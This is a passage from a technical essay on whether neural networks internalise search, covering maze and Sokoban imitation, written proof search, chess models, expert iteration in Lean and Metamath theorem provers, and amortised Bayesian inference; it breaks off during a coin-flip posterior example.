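Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, included a control that Gandhi and colleagues' later comparison lacks. They trained networks to navigate mazes by imitating breadth-first search, which spreads out from the starting cell in all directions until it reaches the goal and then traces the route back. After each expansion, they saved a grid showing which cells the search had visited, which action had reached each one, and which cells lay on the route back. They trained a convolutional network to turn each grid into the next. In a new maze, the program ran this network repeatedly on its own output until the route back reached the agent's cell, then read off the action.

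This method, called procedure cloning, succeeded in 100 per cent of tests on unseen mazes. A network trained only on the actions solved nearly all of its training mazes, apparently by memorising them, but none of the larger unseen mazes (32 by 32 cells).

The control network learned to predict the search grids as an extra output alongside the action, so it was trained on the search procedure but did not have to work through the grids before choosing. This helped in 16 by 16 mazes and made no difference in larger ones. Of the experiments in this section, this one comes closest to testing whether a network absorbs a search it was trained on. In the larger mazes, the network did not absorb the search and had to carry it out each time it chose an action. However, the training sets contained at most 40 mazes, which may be far too few for a network to learn any general method of choosing in one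 pass.

Yang and colleagues also tried procedure cloning on simplified Atari games, with Monte Carlo tree search as the expert. A full record of the search would have been unwieldy, so they kept only the best line it found. The network first predicted a picture of the position at the end of that line, then the actions in reverse order, ending with the one it had to play now. It did better than the action-only network in every game, although its labels contained no failed branches. Part of the benefit of procedure cloning may therefore come from working through the consequences in stages rather than from learning to recover from dead ends.

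### When answers are nearly enough

With more training data, models can do well without seeing any search. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on mazes and Sokoban puzzles solved by A*, a standard path-finding algorithm. A* always explores the option n with the lowest value of

f(n) = cost so far + estimated cost to the goal

In a maze, the estimate is the distance to the goal ignoring the walls. The researchers logged every cell the algorithm explored or added to its list of options, along with both costs. Even a three-step route through a 3 by 3 maze produced a log of nine lines. Some models learned to write the log and then the route, and others learned to write only the route.

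The models trained on logs reproduced both the log and the route without error for more than 90 per cent of the test mazes, even though these outputs often ran to thousands of tokens. With 100,000 training mazes or fewer, the smallest log-trained model, with 15 million parameters, clearly outperformed route-only models with 175 million. The route-only models needed a large training set to match the weakest log-trained model. Their performance also dropped rapidly as the mazes got bigger, while the log-trained models still performed well.

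In one version of the test, each model had 64 attempts at every maze and succeeded if any attempt contained a shortest route. The route-only models still did worse than the log-trained ones, so the number of attempts does not explain the gap here, although it might in Countdown. But a log-trained model wrote about ten times as much in each attempt and therefore did far more computation.

Making the route-only models larger did not help much when training data was scarce. Lehnert and colleagues suggest that such a model has to find direct correlations between the maze and the route, many of which are spurious. If so, extra parameters would let it store more correlations but would not help it identify which ones hold in a new maze.

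The gap was much smaller in Sokoban. The table shows results on 200 unseen puzzles.

| Training label | Parameters | Solved | Solved with a shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 45 million | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Search log and plan | 45 million | 92.5% | 90.8% |
| Plan only | 175 million | 95.7% | 90.0% |
| Search log and plan | 175 million | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| Plan only | 757 million | 96.5% | 92.2% |

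The largest plan-only model solved as many puzzles as any model in the table, within the margin of error, although its training labels contained no dead ends. A model can therefore do well at Sokoban without seeing the search procedure, as did the agents that learned to plan there from rewards alone. The plan-only models had to choose their first move before writing anything else, so they may have worked out a plan internally, as those agents did. Nobody has tested this by running the probes and interventions used on those agents.

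### Shortening the trace

Lehnert and colleagues then trained a model to search with less text. They used a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that a model trained on its logs would produce different searches for the same puzzle. For each Sokoban puzzle in the training set, the 45-million-parameter model wrote 32 sequences, each a search log followed by a plan. From the sequences whose plan was as short as possible, they picked the shortest sequence and, if it was shorter than the original in the training data, replaced the original with it. They trained the model on the new data and repeated the process twice more.

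The final model, Searchformer, wrote searches that were on average 26.8 per cent shorter than A*'s. It solved 93.7 per cent of puzzles with a shortest plan, up from 90.8 per cent, although the margin of error on both figures is about 1.6 points.

To skip these steps and still find the solution, the model must have become better at choosing which option to explore next. It makes those choices in its forward passes, so part of the work of the search has moved from the text into the network. This is partial absorption, but it could come from better rules of thumb, such as recognising hopeless box positions sooner. The model still writes out about three quarters as much search as A* does.

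### Search orders in written proofs

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026), a study of logical proofs, suggests how much of a search a model can leave unwritten. The researchers trained two small Llama models, with about 1 and 3 billion parameters, to prove statements from a list of facts and rules. Unlike the formal theorem provers trained by expert iteration, these models write their proofs in ordinary English. A proof counted as correct only if every step it needed was valid.

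The researchers compared traces from searches with better and worse estimates of the remaining distance to the goal. Suppose Terah is the parent of Abraham, Abraham is the parent of Ishmael and Isaac, and Isaac is the parent of Jacob, and the goal is to prove that Abraham is an ancestor of Jacob. Dijkstra's algorithm, which is A* with the estimate set to zero, will also derive that Terah is an ancestor of Abraham and that Abraham is an ancestor of Ishmael. A search that uses the exact distance to the goal skips both inferences. The written traces contained the inferences but no costs or estimates, so a model trained on them had to choose each next inference without those numbers.

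The untrained models could prove almost nothing. On ProofWriter, a set of fairly small problems, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 93.5 per cent at best. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given only worked examples in its prompt, reached 79.6 per cent. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on A* traces did better than those trained on Dijkstra traces.

On DeepRD, a set of problems with a much larger search space, this order reversed. Models trained on traces from the best-informed search solved relatively few problems, though with few wasted steps. Models trained on traces of Dijkstra's algorithm solved the most. Opedal and colleagues conclude that the exact distance is hard to learn when the search space is large, and expect that training on more than 2,000 problems would help.

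The reversal fits the idea that a model must do in its forward passes whatever the trace leaves out. A step in a perfectly informed trace is right because of where it leads several steps later, so a model can reproduce it only by looking ahead or recognising the situation. A step in Dijkstra's trace depends mostly on what the search has already derived, which the model can read in its own text. The models could manage without most of the detours on small problems but apparently not on large ones, at least with this amount of training. Opedal and colleagues did not train any model on proofs alone, so their study doesn't measure how much better traces are than optimal paths.

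### Search trees written by a chess model

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of adding search to a single model with 2.7 billion parameters. The model learned from text descriptions of positions in chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it lists legal moves with their predicted winning chances and then names the best, so even without search it writes out a comparison of possible next moves before choosing one.

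In external search, as Schultz and colleagues call it, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search using move probabilities and values from the model. The model also predicts the position after each move, so the program needs no game engine. With external search, the model played chess at grandmaster level while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision.

Schultz and colleagues also trained the model to search without a separate program, which they call internal search. The training data included minimax trees written out as text, up to three moves deep, with values from Stockfish for chess. The prompt sets the tree's depth and width, and the model writes the tree, passes the values back to the root and picks a move. They report that the model's strength rises smoothly when it can write a larger tree. The search is internal only in the sense that the model writes all of it.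 By the definitions used for Leela, it is a written search, and it provides no evidence that a single forward pass compares continuations.

One of their examples suggests that the model had not absorbed even a small search. When it listed moves directly, it ranked a move to d6 first. When it wrote out a tree one move deep, with three candidate moves, it found the only winning move, a capture on g6. It could evaluate the position after the capture, but it used that ability fully only after writing the position down. Leela's policy and value heads showed a similar mismatch on the forgotten puzzles.

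### What remains without the search

Molfetta and colleagues trained language models on much smaller extracts from a search. Their experts were networks with tree search that had learned Connect Four, Domineering and two other simple board games through self-play. The expert ran 50 simulations in each position, and a program then described the result in words, giving the chosen move, at most one alternative and at most one reply by the opponent. The program mentioned an alternative only if the search rated that move clearly worse or if the move led to a worse final result, and it left out all visit counts and values. The text reads like a short justification of a move, and a model could not reconstruct the search from it.

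They used these descriptions in two ways. In direct imitation, the model learned to write the description and the move. In self-distillation, the model wrote its own response. A fixed copy of the model, which could read the description, gave probabilities for the next token at each step, and training moved the model's probabilities towards the copy's. To find out how much the search contributed, they repeated the self-distillation with moves from a simple rule-based player that did not search.

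The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 15 unfamiliar games and six sets of mathematics problems. None of the models had access to a search or its results during these tests.

| Training | Games won | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 24.1 |
| Direct imitation of search descriptions | 20% | 30.3 |
| Self-distillation, rule-based player | 35% | 33.9 |
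| Self-distillation, search | 45% | 36.6 |

The rule-based player produced two thirds of the improvement in games and more than three quarters of the improvement in maths, so most of the gain did not require a search. Some of it may have come from learning the format, since the untrained model chose a legal move only 65 per cent of the time. The rest of the gain is uncertain because the test may have been small. All four win rates are multiples of five, which would fit a test of about twenty games, and ten percentage points would then be only two games. With Llama-3.1-8B, the search and the rule-based player led to the same win rate, 50 per cent.

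The models could also still reason in writing with the search switched off, because the prompt asked them to reason briefly before choosing a move. They could use whatever they had learned from the search to write out a comparison of moves.

To test whether the model had learned to choose moves as the search does, Molfetta and colleagues compared its moves with those of a fresh 50-simulation search. The model won more often when its moves agreed with the search's and when the search gave them high values. They describe this as a behavioural signature of distillation. But a model that had learned to play well from any source would show a similar pattern, because strong moves win games however a player finds them.

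### Removing the text altogether

A model that searches without writing would be practical because written traces can get very long. Gandhi and colleagues found that traces for Countdown with five numbers can be 60,000 tokens long, and Lehnert and colleagues warn that traces may grow exponentially with the length of the solution. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) improves written search in Countdown by feeding steps of the optimal solution into the model's own traces. It suggests distillation as an alternative, so that a model would search implicitly.

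How much search a network could absorb depends partly on the size of the problem. With three numbers, Countdown has 12 × 4 = 48 sequences of steps, and a network could plausibly check them all in parallel within a few layers. Each extra number adds only one step to the solution, but a fourth number multiplies the sequences by 24, to 1,152, and a fifth multiplies them by 40, to 46,080. A network would soon lack the capacity to check every sequence in parallel, so it would need to discard most of them early, and its choices would then depend on the quality of its heuristics.

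To test absorption directly, researchers could train a model on full search traces, then gradually delete lines from its labels until it had to give the answer at once. A second model of the same size would train only on the answers, using the same problems and the same number of training steps. If the first model did better on new problems, learning the procedure would have helped it choose in a single pass.

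That would still leave open how it chose, and answering that requires examining its activations. Opedal and colleagues and Molfetta and colleagues both judged their models by the text and moves they produced. In the small Countdown problem, researchers could look for a representation of the rejected branch, in which 2 × 5 leaves 3 and 10. If the target were 13 instead of 10, that branch would succeed and 2 + 3 would fail. If the network represents the outcome of each branch, researchers could replace its activations for the 2 × 5 branch with those from the problem with target 13. A network that compares branches should then switch from 2 + 3 to 2 × 5. If it keeps its answer, its choice probably does not depend on having worked out that branch.

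## What theorem provers learn from expert iteration

Language models that write out a search have to judge for themselves whether each line has failed. In formal theorem proving, mathematicians state theorems in a precise language, so a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof with certainty. A network can guess freely because the checker catches its mistakes, and researchers can run expert iteration on theorems for which they have no proofs. The loop resembles the one for Hex and chess, but most of these provers learn from finished proofs instead of visit counts.

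A Lean proof starts with the theorem as a goal. A tactic is a command that either proves a goal or replaces it with new ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. The remaining goals and the facts available for proving them make up the proof state. A search program inputs a state to the network, which outputs several tactics. The program then runs them in Lean and repeats the process with the resulting states.

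Proof search differs from chess search in two ways. When a tactic produces two goals, the prover must solve both. There is also no list of legal moves, since a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. The network writes each tactic as text, one token at a time, so even a first guess usually takes several forward passes.

### A proof with a failed branch

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a short Lean proof that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The assumption n ≤ m is called h₀. The table shows how a search might find this proof. Steps 1 to 3 are invented, and steps 4 to 7 are the real proof.

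| Step | Goal | Tactic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + k ≤ m + k | `exact h₀` (the goal is h₀ itself) | Lean rejects it |
| 2 | n + k ≤ m + k | `cases k` (treat zero and non-zero k separately) | Two goals: n + 0 ≤ m + 0 and n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1) |
| 3 | n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1) | Cancel the 1 on both sides | n + k ≤ m + k, the original goal |
| 4 | n + k ≤ m + k | `induction k` | The same two goals as step 2, but the second comes with the assumption that n + k ≤ m + k |
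| 5 | n + 0 ≤ m + 0 | `exact h₀` | Proved |
| 6 | n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), with the assumption | Cancel the 1 on both sides | n + k ≤ m + k, with the assumption |
| 7 | n + k ≤ m + k, with the assumption | Use the assumption | Proved |

Steps 2 and 3 are valid mathematics, but they lead back to the start. Induction produces the same two cases along with the extra assumption that step 7 needs. When this search enters the training data, the policy network gets no examples from the first three steps and four from steps 4 to 7, each pairing a goal with the tactic that worked on it.

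### Labels from finished proofs

Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built GPT-f, a prover for Metamath, a proof checker whose only rule is substitution. GPT-f keeps a queue of unproved goals and expands the one it reached through the tactics to which the network assigns the highest probability. Each expansion samples 32 tactics, and an attempt ends after 128 expansions. They then retrained the network on the human-written proofs plus the proofs the search had found. They also trained it to predict whether the search had proved each goal it visited, and used this prediction as a value function in later searches.

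In the example, the second goal from step 2 would count as unproved, even though it is true and the search abandoned it only because another route worked first. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, acknowledge that their own negative examples have this problem. They moved the method to Lean and replaced the yes-or-no label with the length of the shortest proof found, sorted into eleven classes, including one for goals with no proof found. They took data only from successful searches, so theorems that the prover failed to prove contributed no data.

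Lample and colleagues built a search closer to AlphaZero's. Because a proof must establish every goal, each simulation picks a tactic for each open goal and multiplies the goals' values to estimate the chance of completing the proof. If two goals remain, with estimated chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 0.05. The value labels are 1 for a proved goal, 0 for a dead end, and the search's own estimate for other goals it visited often. The policy labels come only from the smallest proof found, where size means the number of steps or, for Lean, the computing time.

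In all three systems, failed branches can affect the value function but never appear as policy labels. Suppose the network originally gave 40 per cent to `cases k`, 30 to `exact h₀`, 20 to `induction k` and 10 to a library theorem that would have finished the proof in one step, but the search never tried the theorem. The label puts all its weight on `induction k`. If each tactic is treated as a single choice, the slopes of the loss are +0.4, +0.3, −0.8 and +0.1, respectively. Training therefore makes the untried one-step proof less likely, along with the two failures. The size of each reduction depends only on the probabilities the network originally gave, not on the search results for that tactic.

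Visit-count labels would have recorded how the search divided its effort, as they did for Anthony and colleagues' Hex network. Lample and colleagues tested a version of this by training on how strongly the search favored each tactic at every goal it had visited often enough. The table compares this method with training on labels from proofs. The Metamath columns give the percentage of theorems proved within eight attempts, and the Equations column gives the percentage of a set of mathematical identities proved at any point during training.

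| Source of the policy labels | Metamath, validation | Metamath, test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search preferences at well-visited goals | 51.6 | 54.4 | 37.5 |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4 | 54.8 | 37.5 |
| Smallest proof of the theorem | 68.6 | 57.4 | 71.3 |
| Smallest proof of every goal solved | 65.0 | 58.8 | 78.1 |

The test column is the fairest measure, because the prover practised on the validation theorems and the identities, though without seeing their proofs. On the test theorems, the network trained on AlphaZero-style labels did slightly worse than one trained only on human proofs, which proved 55.8 per cent. This is probably because many tactics lead to goals that nobody can prove, and the search wastes visits on them. In chess, a second-best move is often still playable, so its share of the visits is useful information.

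Training on every proof found, which left out the failed branches, was hardly better than training on search preferences. Most of the improvement came from choosing the smallest proof, which removes detours that happened to end in success.

Training only on successes also favours theorems the prover can already prove. AlphaProof, the DeepMind system described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), partly corrects for this. After each failed attempt at a problem, it allows about 17 per cent more simulations on the next attempt, up to 16,000, and it gives very little weight to problems it has fully proved.

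### One attempt and many

In these studies, each attempt at a proof is a complete search. One attempt by Polu and colleagues' prover can try 512 × 8 = 4,096 tactics. A network that has learned what the search found should need fewer attempts, but success at one attempt is still not comparable to Leela playing its top policy move without search.

Comparing few attempts with many also bears on a 2025 dispute between Yue and colleagues and their critics. They disagreed about whether reinforcement learning lets a language model find new solutions or only makes it more likely to produce ones it could already find. If training only makes known solutions more likely, the original model should catch up with the trained one when both get enough attempts. The next table shows the percentage of theorems proved before and after expert iteration. One row comes from *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026)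 and describes Reaper-1, a small open prover trained with a method modelled on AlphaProof. The miniF2F test set contains 244 competition problems, and Mathlib is Lean's main library.

| Prover and test set | Attempts | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polu and colleagues, Mathlib | 1 | 56.5 | 63.0 | 6.5 |
| | 8 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 4.6 |
| | 64 | 73.7 | 77.1 | 3.4 |
| Polu and colleagues, miniF2F | 1 | 25.9 | 29.6 | 3.7 |
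| | 8 | 31.1 | 34.5 | 3.4 |
| | 64 | 33.6 | 36.6 | 3.0 |
| Lample and colleagues, Metamath | 8 | 55.8 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | 32 | 61.2 | 72.4 | 11.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, miniF2F | 8 | 54.9 | 78.3 | 23.4 |
| | 32 | 62.3 | 79.9 | 17.6 |

Polu and colleagues' "before" model had already been through one round of training on its own proofs. The gain shrinks with more attempts in three of the four comparisons, which suggests that part of it comes from finding the same proofs sooner. But the untrained provers never catch up, and in Lample and colleagues' experiment they fall further behind. After the first four rounds of reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues' prover solved 40 more problems within 32 attempts and failed on only one that it had solved before. These experiments used too few attempts to show what would happen after thousands.

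In a more direct test, Polu and colleagues also generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty by combining well-known ones. They retrained one prover between rounds of search and kept another's network the same. At the highest level, the retrained prover proved 6 of the 800 inequalities and the other proved none, although neither had been shown a proof at that level. Similarly, Lample and colleagues' prover eventually proved 91.3 per cent of the identities, while their supervised network never passed 36 per cent with about as many attempts.

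For long proofs, the two sides of the dispute may be describing the same change. If a network gets each step of a ten-step proof right 10 per cent of the time, then without backtracking it would write the whole proof about once in ten billion tries. If training raises each step to 50 per cent, that becomes about once in a thousand. Training would only have concentrated probability on tactics the network already knew, but the network could now find a proof that no practical amount of sampling would have found before. Search makes the contrast less extreme, because it can retry one step without starting again.

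### AlphaProof and later systems

AlphaProof's 3-billion-parameter network learned from about 80 million formal problems, most of them machine-translated from about a million problems written in ordinary language. In 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The final version solves about 30 per cent of a set of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach this level even with vastly more search. They describe the network as "internalizing effective proof strategies", which fits the results if it means that the network guides the search better.

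AlphaProof still gains from searching after training. Hubert and colleagues report that increasing its search 360-fold, from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI chips, raised its success rate on Olympiad number theory problems from 38.6 to 61.3 per cent. In combinatorics, the same increase raised it only from 11.2 to 13.5 per cent. AlphaProof can also train on variants of the problem it is trying to solve, which raised the two rates to 75.7 and 20.3 per cent. This training used about a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search, so the comparison does not show that training is a better use of computation than searching.

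Some newer provers write a whole proof in one go instead of using tree search. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, for example, used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, while V2 generates complete proofs. Wang and colleagues list published miniF2F results for several such systems with 32 attempts: 75.6 per cent for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (7 billion parameters), 84.6 per cent for Goedel-Prover-V2 (8 billion) and 86.1 per cent for Pythagoras-Prover (4 billion), a 2026 system. BFS-Prover-V2, which still searches tactic by tactic, has a cumulative score of 82.4 per cent. The list gives only one search budget for each system and no results from before training, so it cannot show how much of the search each network learned to do internally.

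*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the newer provers as sometimes replacing explicit search with "model-internal reasoning". Because these provers write out their steps, their success is not evidence of search within a forward pass. *h1* (2026) goes further by having a model revise its proof over several rounds, using Lean's error messages and a summary of the previous round.

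A high miniF2F score does not always require a network. *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (2026) reports that a search with no learned model solves 50.0 per cent of the test problems in one attempt. Polu and colleagues' trained network solved 36.6 per cent in 64 attempts, though with an older version of Lean. Scores from different years therefore partly reflect improvements in the search program and in Lean.

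### Smaller trees and longer tactics

To examine how training changed Reaper-1's searches, Wang and colleagues measured its proofs and search trees at three stages of training, using only the 151 problems it could solve at all three.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After four rounds | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median positions in the search tree | 901 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean positions in the search tree | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
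| Mean steps in the proof | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Proofs with a single step | 23.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Median characters per tactic in the proof | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Total time Lean spent running tactics, all 244 problems | 699 hours | 1,067 hours | 805 hours |

On a typical problem from this set, the trained prover needs almost no tree search. This is the clearest sign in these studies that training can make the search a network learned from nearly redundant, at least on problems the prover could solve from the start. Most of the change came in the first four rounds, when tactics stayed short, so the network was not simply combining several steps into one tactic.

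But some of the search moved into Lean. Many tactics are solvers that look for an algebraic or numerical argument, and after four rounds the network more often called these solvers and split problems into cases. Lean ran fewer tactics than before but spent more total time running them. In the fifth round, the network started combining several operations in one tactic. Its training had rewarded this by penalizing each tactic equally, however much work the tactic did. Wang and colleagues call the result "search-interaction compression" and do not claim that the prover reasons less.

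### First guesses, distances and plans

The smaller trees are good evidence that expert iteration improves a prover's first guesses. In most of the searches that produced these figures, the network also estimates how far each goal is from a finished proof. AlphaProof's value function, for example, predicts the number of tactics still needed on the longest remaining branch. These estimates could be a step towards planning, since a prover with accurate estimates could compare ways of continuing a proof without trying them.

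The value function's estimates help some provers much more than others. Two rounds of retraining the larger GPT-f network on its own proofs raised its success rate only from 42.6 to 43.2 per cent, while adding the value function brought it to 47.2 per cent. Removing the value function from Lample and colleagues' prover lowered its Metamath test score from 57.4 to 52.2 per cent. For Reaper-1, the value function made a difference of only two problems out of 244, though the proofs were slightly shorter with it. The effect may be small because the search ends after three positions, which limits how much a value function can guide it.

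Predicting length also adds little to predicting success. Polu and colleagues' prover solved 56.3 per cent of Mathlib validation theorems in one attempt with length labels and 55.6 per cent with yes-or-no labels. The first round of training, which introduced the value function, had raised that score by almost ten points but left the score on competition problems at about 28 per cent. The estimates therefore seem to depend on the theorem being of a familiar kind. A network could learn them from surface features, such as the length of the goal or the operations in it, without representing any of the remaining steps. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a separate model to predict the number of remaining steps and shows the prediction beside each suggested tactic. That model also takes the steps so far as input, so it has clues besides the goal.

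Planning would mean choosing a tactic because of later steps. Polu and Sutskever give an example that seems to require it. To prove 3 + 2 = 5 in Metamath, a prover can use the rule that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. It has to supply the middle term B, which isn't in the goal. The library's proof uses 4 + 1, which works because 4 + 1 = 5 is the definition of 5 and 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 is provable. A network could choose 4 + 1 by representing those two later steps, or because it learned from similar proofs that the middle term is often the number before the sum, plus 1.

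After the fifth round of training, 35.3 per cent of the steps in Reaper-1's Lean proofs introduced an intermediate claim or restructured the goal in a similar way, up from 15.9 per cent a round earlier. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network has become better at identifying useful lemmas. This could reflect planning, since a claim is useful only if a later step needs it, but the network could also have learned which claims suit which theorems from the many examples in its training data. Polu and colleagues found that their own prover's intermediate claims were often shallow and that it could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps.

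These results come from proofs, search trees and success rates, not from measurements inside a prover network, so they cannot show whether the network plans or relies on stored associations. Polu and Sutskever suggested using probes to test whether a network's activations represent the truth of a formal statement, but left this to future work. Researchers could test for planning with the 3 + 2 = 5 proof, which needs the definition of 5 only after its first step. They could probe for that definition before the network writes its first tactic, then replace its representation with the one for a different number and see whether the network still writes 4 + 1.

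## Two ways to train a network to output posteriors

Just as theorem provers learn from proofs that a search has already found, a network can learn to output Bayesian posteriors from the results of a slow sampling program run on many datasets. Researchers can also train such a network without a sampler. Comparing the two methods helps separate the effect of the task, computing a posterior, from any effect of using a search-like program to produce the labels.

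### Why posteriors are costly

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis h after data d as

p(h|d) = p(h) · p(d|h) / p(d)

Here p(h) is the prior, the probability of hypothesis h before seeing the data. The likelihood p(d|h) is the probability of the data if h is true, and p(d) is the sum of p(h) · p(d|h) over all hypotheses.

Suppose a bag holds a fair coin and a biased coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time. Someone picks one at random, flips it once and gets heads. The product p(h) · p(d|h) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the biased one. Their sum is 0.65, so the posterior probability of the biased coin is 0.40/0.65, or about 62 per cent.

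That sum has only two terms. If the hypotheses instead differed on fifty yes-or-no questions, the sum would have 2⁵⁰ terms, more than a thousand trillion. If they differed in continuous quantities, such as the weights of a neural network, the sum would become an integral that usually has no exact solution.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the sum. It moves between hypotheses so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. In the simplest version, the sampler proposes a small change to the current hypothesis and compares p(h) · p(d|h) before and after. It always accepts an increase, and it accepts a decrease with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. p(d) cancels out of this ratio, so the sampler doesn't have to compute it. MCMC is an explicit search because it generates, evaluates and compares hypotheses, although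 it is designed to produce a representative set of hypotheses rather than the best one. It can be very slow, especially when the plausible hypotheses form separate clusters.

Sometimes even the likelihood can't practically be calculated. *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016) uses the example of a predator-prey model with random births and deaths. A program can easily simulate a population history, but calculating the probability of a given history is impractical. Older methods run many simulations and keep the parameters whose simulated data fall close to the real data. This makes the posterior too broad, and requiring a closer match leaves hardly any simulations to keep.

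### Training on joint samples

A joint sample is a simulated pair of a hypothesis and data. Training on joint samples has three steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis h from the prior.
2. Simulate data d from that hypothesis.
3. Show the network d, and adjust its parameters to reduce −log q(h|d), where q(h|d) is the probability that it gives to the hypothesis that produced the data.

In the bag-of-coins example, 1,000 simulations of a single flip would produce about 650 heads, 250 from the fair coin and 400 from the biased one. Each label names only the coin that was flipped, but the network receives the same input in all 650 cases. Its loss on them is therefore lowest when it gives the biased coin a probability of 400/650, which is the 62 per cent that Bayes' rule gives.

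The same holds in general. The expected loss is

L(q) = Σ p(h) · p(d|h) · [−log q(h|d)]

where the sum runs over all pairs of h and d. By Bayes' rule, p(h) · p(d|h) equals p(d) · p(h|d). Making this substitution, then adding and subtracting log p(h|d), gives

L(q) = Σ p(d) · p(h|d) · log [p(h|d) / q(h|d)] + Σ p(d) · p(h|d) · [−log p(h|d)]

The first sum is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true posterior to the network's output, which is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The second sum does not depend on the network. Lowering the loss therefore brings the network closer to the posterior on average, even though nobody has computed a posterior. In the coin example, a network that always outputs 50 per cent has an expected loss of 0.693, and the true posterior has 0.642. The difference, 0.051, is the network's average divergence.

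Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, work through the same algebra in the opposite direction, starting from the divergence they want to minimise and arriving at a loss that needs only simulations. Their method uses each simulated pair only once, so the network cannot memorise a finite training set. When real data arrive, the network proposes hypotheses to a sampler, which weights each one by p(h) · p(d|h) / q(h|d). With enough proposals, the weights correct the network's errors. The network therefore guides an explicit sampler, much as a policy network guides a tree search.

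*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) drops both the sampler and the hypothesis. Its prior-fitted networks read a simulated dataset with one value hidden and predict that value in a single forward pass. The same derivation applies with the hidden value in place of h, so the network learns the prediction a Bayesian would make after averaging over all hypotheses. If the network can represent the exact answer, that answer gives the lowest possible loss.

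Müller and colleagues first tested this on Gaussian processes, a family of random curves for which the exact answer is known. The network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from that answer. They then made the smoothness and scale of the curves uncertain, which rules out an exact calculation. The network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than one of them, a leading MCMC method called NUTS. This comparison excludes training time, which is worthwhile only if people use the network on many datasets.

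### Training on a sampler's output

The other method runs a sampler and trains a network to reproduce what it finds. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) traces the idea to Snelson and Ghahramani, who in 2005 trained compact models to approximate Bayesian predictions. Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (2015). Their sampler draws many settings of a network's weights from the posterior given one training set. Averaging the predictions of these networks accounts for uncertainty about the weights, but storing and running them all takes a lot of memory and computation. So each time the sampler produces new weights, a student network takes one training step towards the predictions of the network with those weights.

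They tested the method on a small problem with two inputs and two classes. The table shows how far each method's predictions were from those of a slower, more exact sampler.

| Method | Parameters | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| One network, ordinary training | 40 | 0.246 |
| Sampler, about 1,000 networks | 40,000 | 0.007 |
| Student of the same size as each of the sampler's networks | 40 | 0.031 |
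| Student with a wider hidden layer | 400 | 0.014 |
| Student with two small hidden layers | 140 | 0.009 |

The smallest student did worst. Korattikara and colleagues attribute this to the average of many networks being a more complicated function than any single network. Vadera and Marlin (2019), in *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty*, also report that a student with the same architecture as its teacher may fall short when the posterior is more uncertain.

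A student with 140 parameters is too small to store a thousand networks, so it cannot be repeating the sampler's computation. But this is little evidence about internal search, because the training set is fixed. The sampler has already found the plausible weights, and the student only has to learn the resulting function of two inputs. A new training set would require running the sampler and training a student again. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extends the method from predictions to other averages over the posterior.

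Amortized inference requires more, because one network has to handle any new data. Li, Turner and Liu (2017), in *Approximate Inference with Amortised MCMC*, train such a network in a loop that closely resembles expert iteration. The network draws hypotheses for the data, a few steps of MCMC improve them, and the network then trains to produce hypotheses more like the improved ones. A step of MCMC never moves the distribution of hypotheses further from the posterior, so the network's training targets are always at least as good as its own output. However, the network may copy the improvement badly, and Li and colleagues say the loop isn't guaranteed to converge in general.

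In one experiment, Li and colleagues used the loop to train a model of handwritten digits, in which a network infers 32 hidden numbers from each image. With 5 MCMC steps per round, the model's average log-likelihood on new images was −89.35, where higher is better. With 50 steps it was −78.23, ahead of −80.64 for a standard method without MCMC. The longer search may explain some of this gain, but part of it may have come from a less biased sampler, because each step was a tenth of the size in the 50-step run and they had left out the accept-or-reject test that corrects errors due to large steps.

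### Seven heads in ten flips

A slightly larger coin problem shows how the two kinds of label compare. A coin lands heads with unknown probability θ, which has a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the posterior density is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. This is the Beta(8,4) distribution, with mean 8/12 ≈ 0.667 and standard deviation 0.13.

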